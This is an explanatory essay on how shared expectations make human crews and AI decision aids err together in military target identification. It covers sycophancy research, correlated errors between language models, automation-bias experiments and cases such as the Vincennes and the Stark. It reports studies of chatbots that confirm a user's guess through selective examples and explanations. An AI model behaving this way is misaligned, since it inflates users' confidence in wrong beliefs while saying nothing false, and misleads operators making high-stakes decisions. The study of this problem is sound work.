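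A model can be right to agree with a user, because the user's belief can be evidence. An experienced operator who suspects an attack may have noticed something the model can't access. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, accounts for this by comparing three probabilities from the same model: its estimate with no opinion in the prompt, its estimate when another person predicts the outcome, and its estimate when the user predicts it. The change from the first to the second shows how much weight the model gives to an opinion as evidence. Any further change from the second to the third is a sign of sycophancy, since the same opinion should count equally whoever holds it.

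### How agreement makes a careful person more certain

Batista and Griffiths then asked what sycophancy does to users who reason perfectly. Their model user starts with some data, d₀, and has a degree of belief in each possible hypothesis, h. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a new piece of data, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

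Each hypothesis gains or loses support according to how well it predicted the new data. If the chatbot draws d₁ from the world as it is, repeated updates bring the user closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from the examples one would expect if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and counts each example as fresh evidence, so belief in h* keeps rising even though the examples add no new information about the world.

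Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population of such users learns nothing on average. If 60 percent of users suspect an attacker and 40 percent an airliner, the chatbot pushes each group further toward its own guess, and the average belief stays where it was. But a warship's crew have all heard the same briefing, so most of them would probably type in the same guess and grow more certain of it together.

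To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment with 557 people recruited online. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model. The experimenters gave the model different instructions for different groups.

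| How the model chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the model had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Most people in both groups were wrong, and on average they became more confident. In a fifth group, the model praised participants but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 percent found the rule. Flattery may matter less than the choice of examples, although the groups were too small to confirm this.

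The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The difference in discovery between the groups that saw confirming and contradicting sequences could have been due to chance. The fivefold gap between random sequences and the ordinary model was statistically significant, but it came from a comparison that the experimenters did not plan as a main test. More people in the random group also failed to give a final confidence rating. The task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in a combat information center.

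Every sequence in the experiment did fit the rule, so the model misled people without telling them anything false. An aid on the Vincennes could still have misled the crew in the same way, by reporting that the aircraft was closing, silent and from a military airfield but leaving out that it was climbing. A check for false statements would not have caught the omission.

Language models can also invent reasons for a recommendation. Probasco and colleagues note that these reasons tend to fit what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer, and that they make people more likely to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks the model to justify its answer may therefore get an explanation biased toward what the officer already expects.

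### When the aid's bias returns to the crew

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied how an expectation that has moved from people into a machine can move back to people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. The sets were balanced, but the first participants answered "more sad" about 53 percent of the time.

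Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those answers, and it answered "more sad" about 65 percent of the time. Exaggerating a small bias can help a classifier match more of the human labels. When a picture is too ambiguous to sort, the guess most likely to match is the label people use more often. If people answer "sad" 53 percent of the time, a program that always guesses "sad" in doubtful cases will match more labels than one that guesses "sad" in 53 percent of them. A classifier trained on the correct answers did not show the bias, so the bias came from the human labels.

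New participants then made their own judgments, saw the classifier's answer and could change their minds. They switched in about a third of the cases where the classifier disagreed with them, compared with about a tenth of the cases where another person did. Over the session, their own judgments also shifted toward "more sad". In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate AI made people more accurate, so the harm came from the classifier's bias and not from working with a machine.

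Judging faces in a laboratory is very different from identifying radar tracks, and the participants were untrained and had no responsibility for the result. But the loop requires only people who label doubtful cases, a program that learns from the labels, and more people who see its output. A navy would create those conditions if it retrained an aid on the identifications its crews had made during a campaign.

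Labels from combat could be worse than the ones in the experiment, because destroying a contact often destroys the evidence of what it was. The crew of the Vincennes first reported shooting down an F-14. If engineers had added that day's recordings to a training set before anyone corrected the report, the program would have learned to classify an aircraft climbing along an airway with a civil code as a fighter. It would then have given the next crew to see such an aircraft the same wrong identification.

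## How much is an AI's agreement worth if it expects the same threat?

When a crew has judged a contact hostile and an AI aid then labels it hostile too, the label is evidence only if the aid would have been less likely to give it to an airliner. Probability theory can measure the strength of that evidence, which can be close to zero if the same alert shaped both judgments.

### One alert, counted twice

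Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the contact is an attacker than if it is harmless. Suppose that one in ten contacts of a certain kind is an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 9. This one is approaching without answering the radio. Attackers do that three times as often as harmless aircraft, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the correct estimate is a 25 percent chance that the contact is an attacker.

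Suppose an intelligence alert has led the crew to assume even odds, and the aid has the same assumption built in. Each multiplies its starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3 and reaches 75 percent. If the crew then treats the aid's estimate as a new observation, the crew multiplies its odds by 3 again.

| | Calculation | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct starting odds | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Crew or AI after the alert | 1 × 3 = 3 | 75% |
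| Crew after counting the AI's estimate as new | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |

The crew's final odds are 27 times too high. The alert accounts for a factor of nine and the double counting for a factor of three. A crew that double-counted but ignored the alert would have reached 50 percent, so the bad starting odds add more error than the AI's agreement does.

The estimate would deserve some weight if the aid had used a sensor reading the crew had not seen. If that reading also favored an attack by a factor of three, the crew would be right to multiply the odds by three twice. But the correct probability of an attack would be 50 percent, not 90, because the true starting odds were 1 to 9.

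An aid that disagreed would have been more useful to this crew. If it had kept the odds of 1 to 9, it would have shown 25 percent beside the crew's 75 percent. The odds for those two estimates differ by a factor of nine, exactly as the starting assumptions do.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. The effect depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. With little overlap, even people who make the mistake benefit from advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI leaves them worse off than no AI, and only a much better one makes up for the double counting. With a lot of overlap, it is always better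 to let either the person or the AI decide alone. A more capable AI doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the overlap stays about the same as long as the AI draws on the same sources.

Amin and colleagues conclude that a steadily improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps misusing its advice. That conclusion does not transfer easily to a ship on alert, because the starting odds in their medical example reflect how common the disease really is. An aid acting alone after the alert would avoid the jump to 90 percent, but it would still put the chance of attack at 75 percent.

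### How often both are wrong

Many aids show a label instead of a probability, so it also helps to count mistakes. Suppose that the crew and the AI each call an airliner hostile 20 percent of the time. How often they do so together depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both always misjudge the same airliners. With p as the error rate of each,

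chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a crew and an AI each mistake 20 percent of airliners for threats. Both are wrong about 4 percent of airliners if their errors are independent, 12 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent if the correlation is 1. If an alert raises each error rate to 40 percent, the joint rate at a correlation of 0.5 is 28 percent. A captain who fired only when the crew and AI agreed on a threat would then shoot at more airliners than one who relied on a single judge who had not heard the alert and was still wrong about 20 percent.

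The value of their agreement also depends on how often both recognize a real attacker. Suppose each recognizes one 90 percent of the time without the alert and 97 percent with it, and the correlation is the same for attackers as for airliners. The last column starts from the true odds of 1 to 9.

| Who says "hostile" | For an airliner | For an attacker | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
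| One judge, no alert | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 4% | 81% | 20 | 69% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 86% | 7.1 | 44% |
| Two judges, correlation 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Two alerted judges, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 96% | 3.4 | 27% |

Agreement between two judges who received the alert is weaker evidence than the judgment of one who did not. The crew would not recognize this, because starting from even odds, they would take the agreement to mean a 77 percent chance of attack.

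The most useful figure for a navy testing an aid may be how often the crew is right when the AI is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) separates people's accuracy on items the AI gets right from their accuracy on items it gets wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the crew correctly identifies 40 percent of the airliners that the AI mislabels, but only 30 percent after the alert. The crew's overall accuracy would not show how little protection the crew gives against the AI's mistakes.

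A crew benefits most from an AI that tends to be right when the crew is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the errors of a person and an AI are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can combine their predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement. Amin and colleagues cite 2022 work on image classification by Steyvers and colleagues as a case where AI improved performance. But such results may be too optimistic for a watch team on alert, because the people classifying images had not received the same intelligence briefing as the software's designers.

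### Shared noise and a shared threshold

Two judges can make the same mistake because the same noise misleads both, or because both are too ready to report a threat. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyze such judgments, distinguishes between these causes. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy uses "discriminability" for the ability to tell two things apart and "bias" for the preference for answering "yes" or "no".

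Suppose each contact gives a judge an impression of threat that we can express as a number. Attackers produce higher numbers than airliners on average, but random noise makes the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The judge reports a threat whenever the number exceeds some threshold. In the table above, each judge has a d′ of about 2.1 before and after the alert. The alert lowered their thresholds without making them worse at telling attackers from airliners.

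If two equally good judges average their impressions,

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two judges' impressions, not between their wrong verdicts. Averaging the impressions leaves the distance between attackers and airliners unchanged but reduces the variance of the noise to (1 + ρ)/2 of what it was. With independent noise, a d′ of 2.1 rises to 3.0. At a correlation of 0.5 it rises to 2.4, and at a correlation of 1 it stays at 2.1. By this measure, adding a second judge never makes performance worse, though it may not improve it.

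The formula misses the effect of the alert because it contains no threshold. The alert lowers each judge's threshold from 0.84 to 0.25 standard deviations above the average airliner. Averaging two impressions cancels some of the noise but does not raise the threshold again. At a noise correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts false alarms from 20 to 17 percent without the alert, but only from 40 to 38 percent with it. Even if the noise were independent, false alarms with the alert would still be at 36 percent.

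People who decide together may also change how much evidence they need before reporting something. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion in a change detection task*, 22 pairs looked for changes, first separately and then together. The pairs found 70 percent of the changes, compared with 53 percent for individuals, and told changes from non-changes better than the better member of each pair did alone. They were also more willing to report a change, but this did little harm in that task because false alarms stayed at about 1 percent.

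An automatic alarm has a threshold too, and setting it as low as possible can make the crew less effective. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed automated monitors that alert a person based on current inputs and built-in expectations about what is normal. As *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarizes their result, a person with such a monitor may outperform a person alone only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low. People learn to ignore a monitor that gives too many false alarms.

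### Would a second AI help?

Buying a second language model from another company might only slightly reduce a navy's risk of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of benchmark questions, the rate was 97 percent for two related models from Meta and 99.87 percent for a Google model and one from the company Writer that had no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so a navy that chose the two best models on the market could end up with two that make similar mistakes.

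These models are now old, and the questions did not involve radar tracks. The measurements also compare models only with one another, so a navy would still have to find out how often its aid and its crews misjudge the same contacts. Even so, the results show that using a different supplier does not guarantee independent judgment.

Adding more models helps only up to a limit. Averaging n equally good models multiplies d′ by √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). At a correlation (ρ) of 0.44, nine models perform about as well as two independent ones. This matches the title of a study cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), "Nine judges, two effective votes". At a correlation of 0.5, no number of models can do better than two independent ones.

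### When the expected attack is real

Expecting a likely threat is rational. If half of the silent, approaching contacts that weekend are attackers, 75 percent is the correct estimate. A crew that ignores the alert and settles on 25 percent errs by the same amount in the other direction.

The crew of the frigate USS Stark made that kind of error on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi Mirage F1 fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the Stark never fired a weapon. The crew had known about the jet for an hour. According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's 1987 investigation for the U.S. Navy, the tactical action officer assumed it would fly past harmlessly, and the watch prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 21:03 an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned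 toward the ship. The officer didn't notice the turn until 21:07, the same minute the pilot fired the first missile.

Past experience supported the assumption. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in 1988 that Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Iraq was also practically an ally, and shooting down one of its jets by mistake would have been a serious blunder. Operators on American radar planes reinforced the assumption by calling Iraqi jets "strike support" rather than "hostile".

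But 330 missions without such an attack cannot rule out a true rate of nearly one in a hundred. Briefers had also warned the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before, the captain had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack runs, and another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, kept reporting that this jet was flying a ship-attack profile.

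A one-percent chance of attack was ample reason for a radio call, though not for shooting. Three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the Coontz, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned toward the ship. The crew could prepare for an attack without believing one was likely. The Stark's equipment was probably good enough too. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without its taking the first hit.

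As Sorkin and Woods's analysis would predict, the operator of the ship's receiver that detects enemy radar had also switched off the audible missile warning because it went off too easily and interfered with other work. It is unclear whether the sound would have saved anyone, because neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen.

Less than 14 months later, the crew of the Vincennes, who knew what had happened to the Stark, shot down an airliner. Commanders who respond to a missed attack by telling crews to fire sooner will get more false alarms, unless the crews also become better at distinguishing attackers from airliners.

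### Five missiles

An expectation about what an attack would look like affects the likelihood ratio instead of the starting odds, and it can count against an alarm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) reports that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Relations with the United States were very bad, so Petrov had reason to take an attack seriously. But according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), he believed that the United States would begin a nuclear war only with a massive strike, not with just five missiles, and he reported a malfunction.

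Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this argument can be. Suppose a real first strike would appear as only a handful of missiles one time in 100, while half of all false alarms would look like that. A report of five launches would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of an attack at about 2 percent.

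Petrov was much less sure than that. He told the BBC 30 years later that the odds had been 50-50. He also doubted the alarm because he did not entirely trust the newly installed system, according to RFE/RL, and because radar operators had seen no missiles. If these were the ground radars that watched for incoming warheads, the lack of a sighting was weak evidence against an attack at first. Forden and colleagues write that those radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so even real missiles would not yet have appeared. Petrov's expectation could also have been wrong if the United States had planned a small opening strike against Soviet commanders.

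The computer's confidence was misleading because its five reports were probably not independent. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, and that different clouds caused the successive false launch reports. A single satellite viewing the field from one angle could repeat that mistake many times while the sun was positioned to cause reflections. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in another orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two views of the missile fields would always be free of reflections.

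## Do crews correct each other's expectations and the errors of automation?

A second judge protects a crew only if the two judges tend to make different mistakes. Psychologists tested how well people catch mistakes made by each other and by their machines, mostly between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. The participants were intelligence analysts, air-defense officers, pilots and students. The machines were simple programs that announced events or recommended actions, so the results may not carry over to modern AI aids.

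### Analysts who grew more certain

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave pairs of Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would probably use to attack. They chose a route, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then received three batches of 15 reports, giving a new estimate after each batch. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) write in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that every batch contained three reports favoring each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones.

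Such balanced reports should not change the odds between those two routes. Yet pairs were generally confident in whichever route they had chosen, and their confidence tended to rise. The analysts usually recognized when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than a supporting report. They often called it neutral and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception.

A modest discount is enough to produce this result. Suppose that a pair starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that the attack will come from the north. One report favors the north by a factor of three, and another favors the south by a factor of three, so the two should cancel out. If the pair credits the southern report with a factor of only 1.5,

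4 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 8

and the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

An enemy may really stage a feint, so discounting a report is not always a mistake. But the chance of a feint should reduce the value of a southern report by the same amount for every analyst, including those who expected the attack in the south. Analysts who discount it further because they believe in the northern route count that belief twice, once in the starting odds and again in the weight of the report. (Part of the rise in confidence may still have been legitimate, since reports that favored the two likeliest routes could also have made the third less likely.)

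Cheikes and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different problem. They asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The participants worked alone by email. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among three possible causes after each batch. People who were more confident in a cause tended to rate the next batch of evidence as more favorable to it, with a correlation of 0.31.

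Confirmation bias was common, but participants rarely misread evidence as meaning its opposite, the error found in scenario fulfillment. Of 984 ratings of evidence that the experimenters thought clearly supported or contradicted a cause, only 14 went the opposite way. The participants had up to two hours, could reread every item, and were not under attack, so the experiment can't show how often people misread evidence in a combat information center.

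### When the latest report counts most

Under Bayes' rule, the order of two reports makes no difference, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by ½ gives the same answer as multiplying by ½ first. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested whether order matters to Patriot officers, using the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different action when they received the same information in a different order.

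The Army analysts had clung to their first judgment, but in much of the other research on the order of evidence, the latest evidence had the most influence. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about the Patriot research, Adelman suggested that both patterns can occur because people keep their first impression if they can explain away the most recent information, and otherwise give the most recent information more weight.

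Suppose an aircraft gives a friendly IFF reply and then leaves the corridor reserved for friendly flights. An officer may decide that the pilot is avoiding a storm and keep treating the aircraft as friendly. If the aircraft instead starts jamming the battery's radar, an innocent explanation is much harder to find, and the officer may forget the IFF reply.

Cheikes and colleagues suggest another reason for the conflict: most experiments on order used very little evidence. In one well-known set of experiments, only two critical items varied, and even Adelman's task had only five, compared with 45 reports for the Army analysts. The two explanations fit together, because a long series of doubtful reports gives people more chances to explain something away than a single striking report at the end of a short sequence.

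A crew can hold on to an early expectation for several minutes and still give too much weight to the final report. Both may have happened aboard the Vincennes. The crew could explain away the airliner's civil code and normal flight as a disguise, but they had no such explanation for the late report that it was descending toward them.

Adelman found order effects in two-person Patriot teams as well as in individuals. Two officers who see the same information in the same order have the same opportunities to explain it away, so they may agree only because the order affected them both in the same way.

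### Following the machine against the instruments

In the experiments on automation, researchers gave people automated advice that their instruments showed was wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

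In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both the benefit and the harm of an imperfect aid. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

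The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenter had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 correct responses | 83.0 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 0.2 missed | 2.4 missed |
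| 6 with a wrong instruction | No instruction to follow | 3.9 instructions followed |
| All 100 | 83.7 correct responses | 88.7 correct responses |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12, so they did better overall. The aid is worth using if every event matters equally, but an air-defense crew may be worse off with one, because a rare wrong instruction can lead them to shoot down an airliner.

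The students followed the aid even though they estimated that it was right only about 82 percent of the time. The true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing a student's attitude would have changed the result.

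Mosier, Skitka and Heers found something similar among professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, more experienced pilots in this research were also more likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged.

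The pilots in that study also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which is closer to scenario fulfillment than anything in the analysts' ratings. But they reported these cues afterward, when describing their decisions, so the false memories may have justified the errors instead of causing them. Investigators of the Vincennes faced the same difficulty with crew members who remembered the airliner descending.

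Researchers disagree about why people follow bad automated advice when they could check it. Mosier and Skitka think people use the machine's output to save the effort of searching for information. Others blame excessive trust in the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that both happen. They call the first weak automation bias, in which the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, and the second strong automation bias, in which the operator sees that evidence but follows the machine anyway.

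Whether a second person can catch the mistake depends partly on which form it takes. A colleague who reads out the correct altitude can help in the weak form, because the operator lacks that information. In the strong form, the operator already knows the altitude and may dismiss the colleague too.

None of these experiments tested a machine that confirmed what its users already believed. The students had no reason to expect any particular gauge to enter the red zone. The results show that people will follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, but they don't measure how much more likely people would be to follow it if they already shared its expectation.

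### Why a second person did not help

Skitka's NASA report also describes a second experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same flying task, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, a "pilot" flew and pressed all the buttons. A "copilot" helped watch the gauges and map while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

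The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent of the events independently, both would miss only about 10 percent. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up, so the second student was far from an independent check.

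This may be partly because people work less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Each member of a pair may have assumed that the other was watching the gauges, just as each officer on the AWACS plane apparently assumed that another was watching the Black Hawks. Both students also saw the same announcements from the aid, so a missing announcement could lead both to assume that nothing was wrong.

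The task gave the copilot little chance to help. The multiplication problems took attention away from the gauges, and a copilot who noticed an error still had to tell the pilot in time. The experiment recorded errors but did not establish which of these was the cause. A copilot whose only job was to check the aid might have done better.

Skitka and colleagues also found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. But students who had been told how people come to rely too much on automation followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 percent after ordinary training.

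The explanation had no effect on missed events, probably because a person can check a wrong instruction, but nothing on the message display prompts a check when the aid fails to announce an event. A warship's crew would face the same problem if an aid failed to report that a supposed attacker had begun to climb.

Students with a few minutes of practice are a poor substitute for a trained flight crew. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it didn't test pilots working alone, so it doesn't show whether a lone pilot would have made more of these errors.

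Results from shared intelligence analysis are more encouraging. Working together can reduce confirmation bias or make it worse, depending on the mix of biases in the group. If one member first thinks a contact is an airliner and another thinks it is a fighter, each has a reason to look for what the other has overlooked. If both first think it is a fighter, they may only give each other supporting arguments. A watch team that has heard a single briefing is more likely to resemble the second pair.

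### Bias or expertise?

In most of these experiments, researchers compared people's judgments with a standard, such as probability theory or a gauge known to be accurate, and called a consistent departure from it a bias. Psychologists of the naturalistic school, who study experienced people doing their own jobs, think such comparisons make experts look worse than they are.

Gary Klein, who also defended the Vincennes crew's reasoning, is the best-known member of the school. His research on firefighters found that experienced commanders seldom compared several options. They recognized a fire as similar to earlier ones, imagined how the usual response would work, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. This pattern matching is fast and uses knowledge that laboratory puzzles leave out.

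*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) collects the school's main arguments. In one chapter, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions. In another, Marvin Cohen asks how researchers know a decision was an error, why such errors occur and how much harm they do. In *Overcoming Decision Making Bias*, Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007) warn against applying the findings on bias too broadly to intelligence analysts.

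Cohen's question about how we know that a decision was an error is a serious one for the Iowa experiment, because nobody has established why the turret exploded. The experimenters had to use their own ratings of the evidence as the standard. The correlation between confidence and later ratings doesn't depend on that standard, but it has another possible explanation. A participant who knew a lot about naval guns might have had good technical reasons to favor one cause, and those same reasons could have made the next piece of evidence for it convincing.

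The same experiment gives the naturalistic school some support. Among the former intelligence analysts, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.47 among the other participants. Experience seems to have reduced the bias but not removed it, although the difference was only just statistically significant, with 12 people in each group.

The objection about standards is much weaker against the automation experiments. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so following the aid against a gauge was clearly a mistake. A defender of the naturalistic view could reply that the students had no expertise and that real gauges sometimes fail. But the pilots in the engine-fire simulation were professionals, and their error depended on the kind of checklist they had, so a general lack of skill cannot explain it.

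Expertise appears to help most in familiar situations. *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation* (2018), an Army study of groups of soldiers, found that experienced groups reconsidered their view at the right moments, but only when the type of scenario was familiar. This fits the naturalistic account, in which experts match what they see to patterns they have learned. That skill is limited in unfamiliar situations because the group has no good pattern to match.

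People also need to find out whether they were right. By the 1970s, when American weather forecasters gave a 70 percent chance of rain, it rained very close to 70 percent of the time. Forecasters make such predictions constantly and learn the answer within a day or so. An air-defense crew may go through a deployment without seeing a real attack, and may never learn what many of the unidentified contacts on their screens were. Their experience can make them quick and confident without making them as accurate as the forecasters.

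## What do experiments on AI advice in target identification show?

The automation experiments of the 1990s used gauges and checklists. More recent studies ask people whether an aircraft or a drone's target is friendly or hostile, then show them advice from an AI. In one of these studies, people often abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and almost never reconsidered an answer when it agreed. The usual measure of automation bias counts only the correct answers people abandon, so it misses the wrong answers they keep when the AI agrees.

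### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

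After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and participants could change their minds. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The experimenters randomized the type of team member, its testing and training status, and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. This understates how readily they gave way when the advice disagreed with them, because advice that is randomly right half the time also matches a person's answer half the time, however accurate the person is. If participants rarely switched when the advice matched their answer, they gave way in roughly 46 percent of disagreements.

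The estimated chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. But switching is not necessarily an error, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. The estimate for people with the most AI background is also based on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

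Participants who had done badly in practice switched more often. This is reasonable, since someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance.

Horowitz and Kahn's next study gave a reason to doubt their argument that the public could stand in for military operators. They had made that argument because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform such a task differently.

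### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent.

The paper gives two sets of switching rates. The rates are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in the text. The text also gives separate civilian rates of 12.1 percent with an AI adviser and 11.1 percent with a human one. These add up to 23.2 percent, so they seem to be the switches for each type of adviser divided by all the recommendations, which makes each rate about half what it should be. The cadets' figures fit this explanation only roughly, adding up to 12.6 percent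 instead of 14. The table rates are probably right, and in both sets civilians switched more than one and a half times as often as cadets.

The cadets also responded more sensibly than the civilians to what they knew about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The civilians paid almost no attention to the testing, although it was the only information they had about the adviser's reliability.

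Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. They counted an error whenever the AI was wrong and the participant switched to its answer. Cadets made this error in 3.9 percent of all their easier rounds with an AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

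Kahn and colleagues think military education, including training with AI, may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The AI part of this explanation has little support in their own analysis, since AI background had no significant relationship with automation bias after they controlled for the other differences. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course, mostly men, and took the survey three years after the civilians. Selection or effort could account for some of the gap.

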